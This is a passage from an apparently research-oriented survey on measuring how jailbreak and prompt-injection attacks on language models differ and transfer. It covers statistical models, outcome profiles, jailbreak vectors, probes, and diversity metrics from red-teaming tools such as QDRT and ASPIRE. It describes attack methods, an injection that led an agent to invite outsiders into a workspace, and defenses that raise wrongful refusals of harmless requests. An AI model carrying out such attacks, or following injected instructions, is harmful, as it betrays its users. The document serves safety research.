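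The Rasch model is also too simple in assuming that all prompts separate resistant targets from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted related statistical models to the responses of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Within every benchmark, the sharpness of the prompts varied about tenfold. By choosing each prompt according to a language model's earlier responses, they could estimate its score on several of the benchmarks with only about ten prompts. Helm, Liu and Yang chose their probes at random, so both the map and the Rasch model might do better with more carefully chosen ones.

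### Borrowing a defense from a similar model

Helm, Liu and Yang also asked whether a defense that works on one model works on its neighbors. Their defense puts one example before each prompt, an attack followed by another model's refusal. They chose the best of 220 such examples for each of 23 "development models" by testing on 99 attacks. They then used the chosen examples on other models and measured how much the success rate of 550 attacks fell.

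The table compares three ways of choosing the source of a model's defense. The first two rows cover the 30 target models that had a development model from the same provider.

| Comparison | Phrase list | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in success rate, defense from the nearest model on the map | 32.7 points | 22.1 points |
| Fall in success rate, defense from a model by the same provider | 28.6 points | 21.2 points |
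| Advantage of the nearest model over a random one (51 targets) | 3.8 points | 1.4 points |

Defenses transfer better between nearby models, but the advantage over choosing a model from the same provider is less than one point with the stricter judge. That advantage also depends on how many dimensions the map has. The researchers chose the map by cross-validation, and with four or more dimensions the advantage was not statistically significant under GPT-4o mini. The advantage over a random development model persisted in every map they tried, under both judges.

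The map may mainly help to avoid weak examples. One of the 220 examples was the best choice for about 40% of the models. On the 15 targets that received every defense, using the best single example for all of them reduced the success rate by 28.2 points, compared with 27.6 points from choosing the nearest model each time. Under GPT-4o mini, both methods reduced it by 15.0 points. However, the best single example must first be found, while the map gave almost the same benefit without testing every example on every target.

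The defense also makes models refuse harmless requests. The share of 100 harmless probes that the development models answered fell from 73% to 41% when scored with the phrase list, and from 68% to 47% when scored by GPT-4o mini. In a check on 11 models with new attacks, the increase in wrongful refusals roughly canceled out the reduction in successful attacks. Choosing the defense by distance on the map made this tradeoff no better or worse than choosing it by provider or at random. So a defense transferred between neighbors seems mostly to make models refuse more often, whether or not the request is harmful.

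### Distances between attack categories

One result in the study appears to strongly support semantic similarity as a predictor. Helm, Liu and Yang built a separate map of the models from the probes in each of the 11 harmful categories. Roughly speaking, two maps are close if the same models are similar in both. They then compared the distances between the categories' texts in embedding space with the distances between their maps. The correlation was 0.649, so categories with similar text tended to produce similar maps.

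Eleven categories give 55 pairs, but each category appears in ten of them, so the pairs aren't independent. The researchers used a Mantel test, which accounts for this by shuffling the category labels many times and checking how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as high.

The correlation concerns whole categories, the smallest of which has 88 prompts, so it doesn't show whether two particular prompts with similar embeddings succeed together. It also concerns maps of models rather than transfer of attacks. If one chatbot answers every question about fraud in short lists and another in long explanations, they will probably do the same for questions about illegal trade. The two topics will then produce similar maps even if different attacks work on each.

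The categories are rather rough. To avoid very small groups, the researchers put prompts about self-harm and cyberbullying under hate speech, and prompts about animal abuse under violence. This may have blurred real differences between topics, so other groupings could have produced a higher or lower correlation.

### How averaging strengthens a correlation

A correlation of 0.649 is much stronger than the one implied by Ball and colleagues' finding that similarity explains at most 4.8% of the variance in transfer between single requests. The two studies measure different things, but averaging alone could produce a gap this large.

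Suppose that transfer between two prompts depends slightly on their categories. For single pairs of prompts, this category-level signal explains 4% of the variance, which is a correlation of √0.04 = 0.2. The other 96% is noise, in the sense that it comes from the particular prompts and from chance. Now put the pairs into a table with one cell for each combination of categories, and average the outcomes in each cell. The signal is the same for every pair in a cell, so averaging leaves it alone. The variance of the noise is divided by the number of pairs, n, as long as they are independent:

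correlation = √(0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96/n))

| Independent pairs per cell | Variance from the signal | Variance from noise | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.096 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.0096 | 0.90 |

With 100 pairs per cell, the correlation across cells is about 0.90, although similarity predicts the outcome for a single pair no better than before. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.649 across cells would require a correlation of only 0.085 across single pairs, where similarity would explain less than 1% of the variance.

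In practice, the pairs overlap. Two categories with 90 prompts each form 8,100 pairs, but each prompt appears in 90 of them, so averaging removes less noise than it would if the pairs were independent. The calculation still shows that a high correlation between categories and a negligible one between prompts can both be right, but it doesn't show how large the effect for single prompts was in Helm, Liu and Yang's data.

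For defenses, they divided pairs of models into ten groups by distance and found that the average benefit of a borrowed defense fell as distance grew, with a rank correlation of −0.88 under the phrase list and −0.82 under GPT-4o mini. These correlations are also between group averages, so they don't show how well distance predicts the benefit for one pair of models. Both were calculated with the distances before multidimensional scaling. With distances on a two-dimensional map, the correlation under the phrase list was −0.44 and not statistically significant.

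The correlation between categories may be the relevant one for choosing which topics to include in a test. But averages can be badly misleading when a tool has to decide whether to delete one prompt from a particular pair of similar prompts.

### A general readiness to refuse

Each category's map can also be used to predict susceptibility to attacks in other categories. The harmless probes predicted susceptibility about as well as the median harmful category (hate speech). The best predictor was adult content and the worst was cybercrime. The harmless probes' result suggests that much of what the maps capture is a general disposition of each model. If each topic had its own separate weakness, a map built from fraud prompts would predict little about other topics, and harmless probes would be nearly useless.

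The harmless probes, however, share the form or style of the harmful ones, according to Helm, Liu and Yang. A cautious model may refuse many of them, and that caution could be what makes the probes informative. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests on two benchmarks were worse at answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77. It's less clear that ordinary questions, such as ones about recipes or geography, would be as informative.

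This disposition doesn't explain all the differences between models either. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis, a single underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in ability between models across the eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. One of the three was truthfulness, which was almost unrelated to strictness about refusing, so part of the gap between 47% and 77% reflects the choice of benchmarks.

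A test on one benchmark avoids that problem. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analyzed how 81 models responded to 398 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They estimated a separate refusal ability for each of seven topics. Apart from copyright, the abilities often correlated at about 0.65 to 0.85, so a model that is strict about one topic is usually strict about the others. Copyright correlated with the other topics at only 0.34 to 0.64, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on whether the model memorized it.

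Stewart and colleagues also used log-loss, a penalty that is larger for confident mistakes, to compare how well statistical models predicted held-back responses. The best version with a single ability had a log-loss of 0.322, and the version with seven topics had 0.255. A version that divided the prompts into direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and copyright requests did almost as well, at 0.258. Even without the copyright prompts, a version with separate abilities for direct requests and scenarios did slightly better than one with a single ability (0.278 against 0.293). So language models have partly separate strengths and weaknesses, but how a request is presented seems to explain them about as well as its topic does.

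### Embedding responses instead of prompts

The map still depends on embeddings, but it avoids some of the faults of comparing prompts because it compares responses to the same probe. These responses mostly share a topic, so differences in topic, which dominate the similarity of prompts, matter less. The encoder mainly has to distinguish a refusal from an answer, which should be easier than telling whether two differently worded attacks exploit the same weakness. Subtracting one table from the other also cancels any component shared by all embeddings.

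Some errors remain possible. A response that opens with a long warning and then gives the harmful information could be close to a refusal. Two refusals could also be far apart because one is a single sentence and the other explains its reasons at length.

Helm, Liu and Yang checked whether their predictions depended on the encoder by repeating them with four others, from OpenAI, Google and the BGE family. With five probes and the phrase list as judge, the combined method's average error was 0.050 to 0.054 lower than the plain success rate's, depending on the encoder. With 50 probes, it was 0.003 lower with every encoder. The map alone is a better test of the encoder's effect, because the combined method partly relies on the plain success rate, which needs no encoder. With five probes, the map's advantage over the plain success rate was 0.031 with the original encoder and 0.038 with OpenAI's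 larger one, so the choice matters a little. The number of dimensions mattered more, since a one-dimensional map had an advantage of only 0.005.

All these maps require every model to answer the same probes. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, remove this requirement by reintroducing prompt similarity. They compare every response from one model with every response from another, giving more weight to pairs whose prompts are closer in embedding space. If only identical prompts receive any weight, the method reduces to the original one. On two collections of benchmarks, with one query per task, the new method reduced the average error from 0.171 to 0.137 and from 0.116 to 0.070. With eight queries per task, the error fell less, from 0.111 to 0.109 and from 0.078 to 0.060.

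These benchmarks mostly test abilities such as mathematics and translation, so the gains may not carry over to attacks. The method also adds up many comparisons to estimate how similar two models are. A weak relationship between prompts can be enough for that, without establishing whether any two prompts are equivalent.

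## Grouping attacks by their effects

The maps in the previous section compare models by their responses to the same prompts. We can use the same kind of data to compare attacks by the models they work on. Two attacks are then similar if they work on the same models, even if their texts are very different. Other methods compare how attacks change a model's activations, or label each attack by its style and the harm it causes.

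### Outcome profiles

An outcome profile lists the successes and failures of one attack over a fixed set of models or requests. Collecting profiles over models means attaching each attack to the same request, sending each resulting prompt to every model, and having a judge score the responses. Each attack needs several tries on each model because the result of a single try depends partly on chance.

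Suppose we try three attacks, A, B and C, on eight library chatbots, each running on a different model. A and B are close paraphrases, while C's text is completely different. We record a 1 when an attack gets a chatbot to reveal the ending of a novel.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (paraphrase of A) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
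| C (different text) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple measure of overlap is the number of models on which both attacks succeed, divided by the number on which at least one does. It is 1/7 for A and B, and 4/4 for A and C. Grouping the attacks by profile therefore puts A with C, whereas grouping them by embedding would put A with B.

All three attacks have the same success rate, so the rate alone doesn't distinguish them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* that two real attacks with similar success rates might likewise exploit quite different vulnerabilities and need different defenses.

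If each attack worked on four of the eight models, picked at random, C would match A exactly only one time in 70, so an exact match is decent evidence for a single pair. But 100 attacks form 4,950 pairs, and about 71 of those would match exactly by chance, so eight models are far too few to sort a large collection. The evidence is also weaker if models 1 to 4 are all fine-tuned versions of the same base model, because their four matching results are closer to one independent result.

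### The base-rate trap

Attacks that succeed often will overlap a lot even if they have nothing in common. Suppose two independent attacks each succeed on 80% of models. Both succeed on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of models, and at least one succeeds on 96%, so the expected overlap is 0.64/0.96, or about two thirds. In general, for two independent attacks with the same success rate p, it is roughly

expected overlap = p / (2 − p)

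This gives an overlap of 0.05 for attacks that succeed 10% of the time and 0.90 for attacks that succeed 95% of the time. A tool that merged attacks with an overlap above 0.6 would therefore merge most strong attacks but hardly any weak ones.

Using the correlation between two profiles instead of the overlap solves part of the problem. If the attacks are independent, the expected correlation is 0 whatever their success rates. However, differences between models can still produce a correlation. Suppose any attack succeeds 90% of the time on half the models, which are weak, and 10% of the time on the other half, which are resistant. Two attacks then both succeed on 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41% of models, compared with the 25% expected from two independent attacks with 50% success rates. The correlation is (0.41 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.64, even though the attacks have nothing in common except that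 both succeed more often on weak models.

### Leftover correlation

The remedy is to look for correlation left over after accounting for the strength of each attack and the resistance of each model:

1. Estimate these strengths and resistances from all the outcomes, for example with the Rasch model.
2. Use them to predict the probability of success for each attack on each model.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual outcome.
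4. For each pair of attacks, correlate the remainders across models.

In the example with weak and resistant models, the leftover correlation is about 0. It becomes positive when two attacks keep succeeding or failing together, contrary to the predictions. Shared results count for much more when they are unexpected. If both attacks beat a model on which each had a 5% chance, the remainders are 0.95 and 0.95, and their product is 0.90. If each had a 95% chance, the product is only 0.0025.

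The predictions have to be accurate, though. The Rasch model assumes that all attacks separate weak models from resistant ones equally well. It might therefore predict success rates of 80% on weak models and 20% on resistant ones for two attacks that each actually succeed 95% of the time on weak models and 5% on resistant ones. Both attacks then do better than predicted on weak models and worse on resistant ones, which gives them a leftover correlation of 0.32 even if they don't exploit a shared weakness.

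Estimating each attack's sharpness too can avoid this, but it requires many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 HarmBench prompts with the highest estimated sharpness in one half kept only 38% of it in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward typical values raised this to 76%.

Very small sets of attacks cause a different problem. Fitting the Rasch model makes the remainders for each target model add up to roughly zero, so if one attack does better than predicted, the others must do worse overall. With three attacks, this forces the correlations between the attacks' remainders to average about −0.5, whereas with 100 attacks the effect is about −0.01.

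Trying 100 attacks ten times each on 80 models produces 80,000 responses to judge. Each correlation would still have a random error of about 0.11, so a leftover correlation of 0.2 would barely stand out. Among the 4,950 pairs of attacks, about 250 unrelated ones would pass a test with a 5% error rate.

For someone who only cares about one target, it's better to collect profiles over requests than over models. The predictions then come from the strength of each attack and the difficulty of each request. There are many more requests than models, and using 1,000 requests would reduce the random error to about 0.03.

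Even a real leftover correlation may have nothing to do with safeguards. Two attacks that use ciphers will fail together on models that can't read ciphers, including models that are otherwise easy to attack. Judge errors can also make attacks look alike. After the method groups attacks that behave alike, researchers still have to find out why they do.

No published study seems to group real attack strategies by leftover correlation. Chang and colleagues subtracted the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request, but used the remainder to compare models. Helm, Liu and Yang sent 2,622 attacks to about 80 models, and the results would be suitable data. Those attacks form more than three million pairs, so starting with groups of attacks would probably be better than starting with single ones.

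In the closest existing analysis, Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single ability to refuse could explain how 81 models responded to HarmBench. They correlated the results for every pair of prompts and counted the separate patterns that stood out from random data with the same pass rates. A single ability should produce one such pattern, but they found several.

They also fitted statistical models that found their own dimensions without using the prompts' topics. The log-loss on held-out responses was 0.470 with one dimension and 0.287 with two, and it barely improved with up to ten. A one-dimensional model that also gave each prompt a minimum pass rate reached 0.322, so about 80% of the improvement is possible without a second dimension. The rest is better evidence that some prompts share something beyond their difficulty. However, these prompts are harmful requests, some of them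 inside a longer scenario, and the result may not hold for attack strategies.

Stewart and colleagues also matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on overall refusal ability and found that they still differed on a handful of prompts. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched the models on ability for the relevant type of prompt instead. An apparent difference between developers can therefore result from measuring resistance too broadly, and leftover correlations between attacks could arise the same way.

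### Jailbreak vectors

Outcome profiles reveal which attacks work together but not what they do inside the model. To study this, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery calculated "jailbreak vectors" in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, which they first posted in 2024 and published in 2026. (Ball also led the study of adversarial suffixes.) A jailbreak vector is the average change in a model's activations when one type of attack is applied to a set of requests:

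jailbreak vector = average of (activation with the attack − activation without it)

The procedure requires a model with accessible activations and the same requests with and without each attack. The model only has to process each prompt once, so comparing the vectors takes no generated responses and no judge.

The vectors of different attack types mostly had cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.6. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have similarities close to 0, so the attacks change the activations in partly similar ways. But the similarity could come from a trivial shared effect, such as making the prompt longer. If a shared component accounts for half of each vector's squared length, and the rest is unrelated, every pair has a similarity of 0.5. Adding harmless text to the same requests would show how much of the similarity comes from the extra text alone.

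Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery also subtracted the vector of one attack type from the model's activations while it processed attacks of another type, with random vectors as a control. Subtracting the attack vector made the other attacks less effective. In the published abstract, they emphasize that this worked between "semantically-dissimilar classes" of attack and suggest that the attacks may exploit a common mechanism. If so, measuring diversity by embedding distance would overstate how diverse these attacks are.

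The geometry helps explain why the subtraction works. If two vectors are equally long and have a similarity of 0.5, subtracting the first cancels half of the movement along the second, which may be enough to make the model refuse.

However, a defense that stops two attacks doesn't prove that they exploit the same weakness. Subtracting a jailbreak vector may just make the model more likely to refuse. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction, and the same effect could stop almost any attack, however it works. A random vector doesn't control for this, because it has no particular tendency to cause refusals. A better check is whether the model still answers harmless requests after the subtraction.

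Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery suggest that the common mechanism is making the prompt seem less harmful to the model, and they found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce this perceived harmfulness. This can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier finding, cited by Kumar and Ahuja (2026) in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, is that models still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and hypothesizes that some attacks exploit this divergence by suppressing refusal directly. Such attacks would exploit a different weakness from those that hide the harm.

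### Evidence for separate mechanisms

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) argue that different attacks use different features. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether each attack would succeed. When the training and test data included the same methods, the probes' accuracy was more than 80% on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two.

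They then took the ten most successful methods and left out one at a time. Average accuracy on the left-out method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. The probes transferred better only on a Mistral model, which they describe as having no safety fine-tuning.

This is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it seems, because a probe can predict success well just by recognizing the attack method. Suppose one method succeeds 80% of the time and another 20%, and the data contain equal numbers of both. A probe that always predicts success for the first and failure for the second is right 80% of the time without any information about why either works. It would have no basis for predictions about a new method, even if all the methods exploited the same weakness. Kirch and colleagues balanced successes and failures in their data, but that prevents this problem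 only if the balance holds within each method. On Llama-3.1-8B, success rates varied a lot between methods, with a median of 4% and a maximum of 40%.

The features the probes found still seem to affect the model's behavior. When Kirch and colleagues shifted activations in the direction the probes associated with success, the attack success rate nearly doubled. So the probes detected more than which attack method was used, but this result doesn't show how many mechanisms there are.

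Probes can transfer well when they have an easier task. *BASIS* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads. Its probes only detect whether an injection is present. Probes trained on one of six injection types worked on the other five, typically with a log-loss of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Attacks can evidently share features that make them detectable without sharing what makes them succeed.

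Kumar and Ahuja explain each attack separately instead of looking for one explanation that covers them all. Their method, LOCA, compares a successful attack with the original request, which the model refuses. It breaks the model's activations into interpretable concepts, then copies individual concepts from the refused request into the attack, one token at a time, until the model refuses. On a Llama chat model, this took six changes on average, while earlier methods generally failed even after 20.

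One could group two attacks together if the same changes stop both. But several different sets of six changes may stop the same attack, so two attacks with different sets could still exploit the same weakness.

The choice of layer also matters. In early layers, LOCA's most important changes were to the tokens of the request itself. In later layers, they were almost all to punctuation and the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. Nearly all successful attacks should look somewhat alike if measured late enough, because the model is about to comply in every case. The findings of Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery and those of Kirch and colleagues may therefore be compatible, if attacks start out differently but end up having a similar effect just before the model answers.

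Interventions also take more computation than comparing vectors. Testing the vector for each of 35 attack types on the other 34 types takes 1,190 combinations, and each combination requires enough responses to estimate a success rate.

### Labels for style and risk

The most practical alternative to embedding distance is to label attacks and count the labels. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) object to embedding distance because prompts whose embeddings are far apart aren't necessarily different attacks. They add that a distance threshold is hard to choose, since setting it too high or too low harms either the quality or the diversity of the attacks.

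Their system, QDRT, uses a grid with 14 risk categories, such as privacy and elections, and 11 attack styles, such as role play and slang. Each of the 154 cells holds the prompt that drew the most harmful response for that combination, according to a judge. During training, the attacker is told which cell to aim for, and its reward is the average of

P(category) × P(style) × P(unsafe)

where each factor is a probability assigned by a judge. If the judges give 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the reward is 0.36. An attack gets little reward for being harmful in the wrong category or for using the wrong style.

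Coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt, and the QD-Score is the sum of P(unsafe) over all cells. The table compares QDRT with GFlowNets, an earlier method that uses embedding distance to keep its attacks varied. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Target | Coverage, GFlowNets | Coverage, QDRT | QD-Score, GFlowNets | QD-Score, QDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 96% | 80.2 | 102.2 |
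| Gemma-2-9B | 75% | 98% | 77.0 | 93.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 98% | 101.3 | 130.2 |

Wang and colleagues summarize this as a 27.63% relative improvement in coverage over GFlowNets. The absolute gains are 18 to 23 percentage points. QDRT's higher QD-Scores come mostly from filling more cells, because the average score per filled cell is about the same for both methods (0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets on Llama).

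QDRT was trained to fill this grid, so it would be expected to do this better than a method trained for something else. The same judges also assigned the labels in both training and evaluation, so Wang and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the styles. QDRT's scores fell to between 91.9 and 117.4 but stayed well above GFlowNets', which were between 71.7 and 91.8. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on how one judge labels styles such as role play, although it could still depend on the list of styles.

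QDRT trains several attackers at once and took about 48 hours, compared with 112 for GFlowNets. Labeling the style adds little work, since judges have to process the responses anyway and need only one more call.

### ASPIRE's diversity indices

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to count vulnerabilities in AI agents. The paper's tool searches for prompt injections that make an agent do something its user didn't ask for. It labels each injection by its consequence, its method, and the environment that contains it, such as an email or a calendar. Each combination of the three labels that succeeds at least once counts as a unique vulnerability. The tool found up to 96 of them, at an average cost of $0.23 to $2.00 each.

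To measure how evenly the vulnerabilities are spread over K categories, He and colleagues use two indices. Writing p for the share of vulnerabilities in a category, with sums over all categories, they are

normalized Shannon entropy = − Σ p ln p / ln K

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ p²

The entropy is 0 if all vulnerabilities fall into one category and 1 if all categories are equally common. The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two vulnerabilities drawn at random belong to different categories. (He et al. also apply a small correction for drawing without replacement.) With four categories and shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is 0.68 and the Gini–Simpson index is 0.48. With equal shares, they are 1 and 0.75. Entropy is more sensitive to rare categories, while the Gini–Simpson index mostly reflects the common ones.

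| Attacker model | Entropy, methods | Entropy, consequences | Gini–Simpson, methods | Gini–Simpson, consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.775 | 0.903 | 0.674 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.765 | 0.874 | 0.665 | 0.709 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.794 | 0.770 | 0.680 | 0.623 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.768 | 0.593 | 0.663 | 0.475 |

The four attackers used a similar mix of methods, but Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite concentrated on fewer kinds of consequence. Embedding distance could easily miss this because injections with the same consequence can be worded very differently.

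Both indices depend on how finely one divides the categories. If vulnerabilities are spread evenly over three methods, the entropy is 1 when the list contains only those three, but 0.61 when it contains six. He and colleagues count 43 different consequences in their largest set, but no distribution over 43 categories could give both an entropy of 0.903 and a Gini–Simpson index of 0.736. They must have calculated the indices over broader types of consequence, or averaged them over smaller sets.

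### Do different labels mean different weaknesses?

People choose the labels, which may not match the model's weaknesses. In one case that He and colleagues describe, an agent took email addresses from the title of a Slack channel and invited outsiders to the workspace. They attribute such failures to agents not checking where information comes from. An agent with that flaw may also trust a calendar entry or a file, and each would count as a separate vulnerability. The 96 combinations could therefore come from far fewer flaws, in which case the cost per flaw is higher than the cost per combination.

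Fixing one flaw and seeing which combinations disappear would help settle this. He et al. tested three general defenses, which reduced the number of combinations from 96 to between 78 and 89. But the defenses weren't aimed at a particular flaw, and the tool searched again each time, so the result is weak evidence of which combinations belong together.

QDRT has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues note that it's usually easier to transfer a style to another risk category than the reverse, so they divide the grid among their attackers by style. A single weakness that lets a style work in every category would fill 14 cells, or 9% of the grid. Some of the styles are also similar. Hypotheticals, historical scenarios and role play all present a request as something other than a real plan, and all three might work on a model for that reason.

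A single label can also cover several weaknesses. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts attacks into seven families by mechanism. One family, impersonation and fictional scenarios, appears in 51% of the dialogues analyzed. If each dialogue had only one label, splitting that family in half would raise the Gini–Simpson index by 0.13, even though the attacks would be the same.

Other taxonomies divide attacks differently. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) translates a seven-family taxonomy of this kind into its own categories, and one family, data poisoning, corresponds to three of them: large numbers of examples, false premises, and commitments built up over several messages. *PIAtlas* leaves automatically generated attacks out of its categories because automation is a way of finding attacks. Xu and colleagues do have a category for attacks written by language models. This category is sensible for organizing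 research papers, but two attacks written by language models can work for different reasons.

Wang and colleagues leave the effect of using other taxonomies to future work, which could study it with outcome profiles. If hypotheticals and historical scenarios still succeed and fail together after accounting for their strength and the difficulty of each request, that would be a reason to merge the two labels. If role-play attacks fall into two groups whose outcomes don't correlate, the label probably needs splitting.
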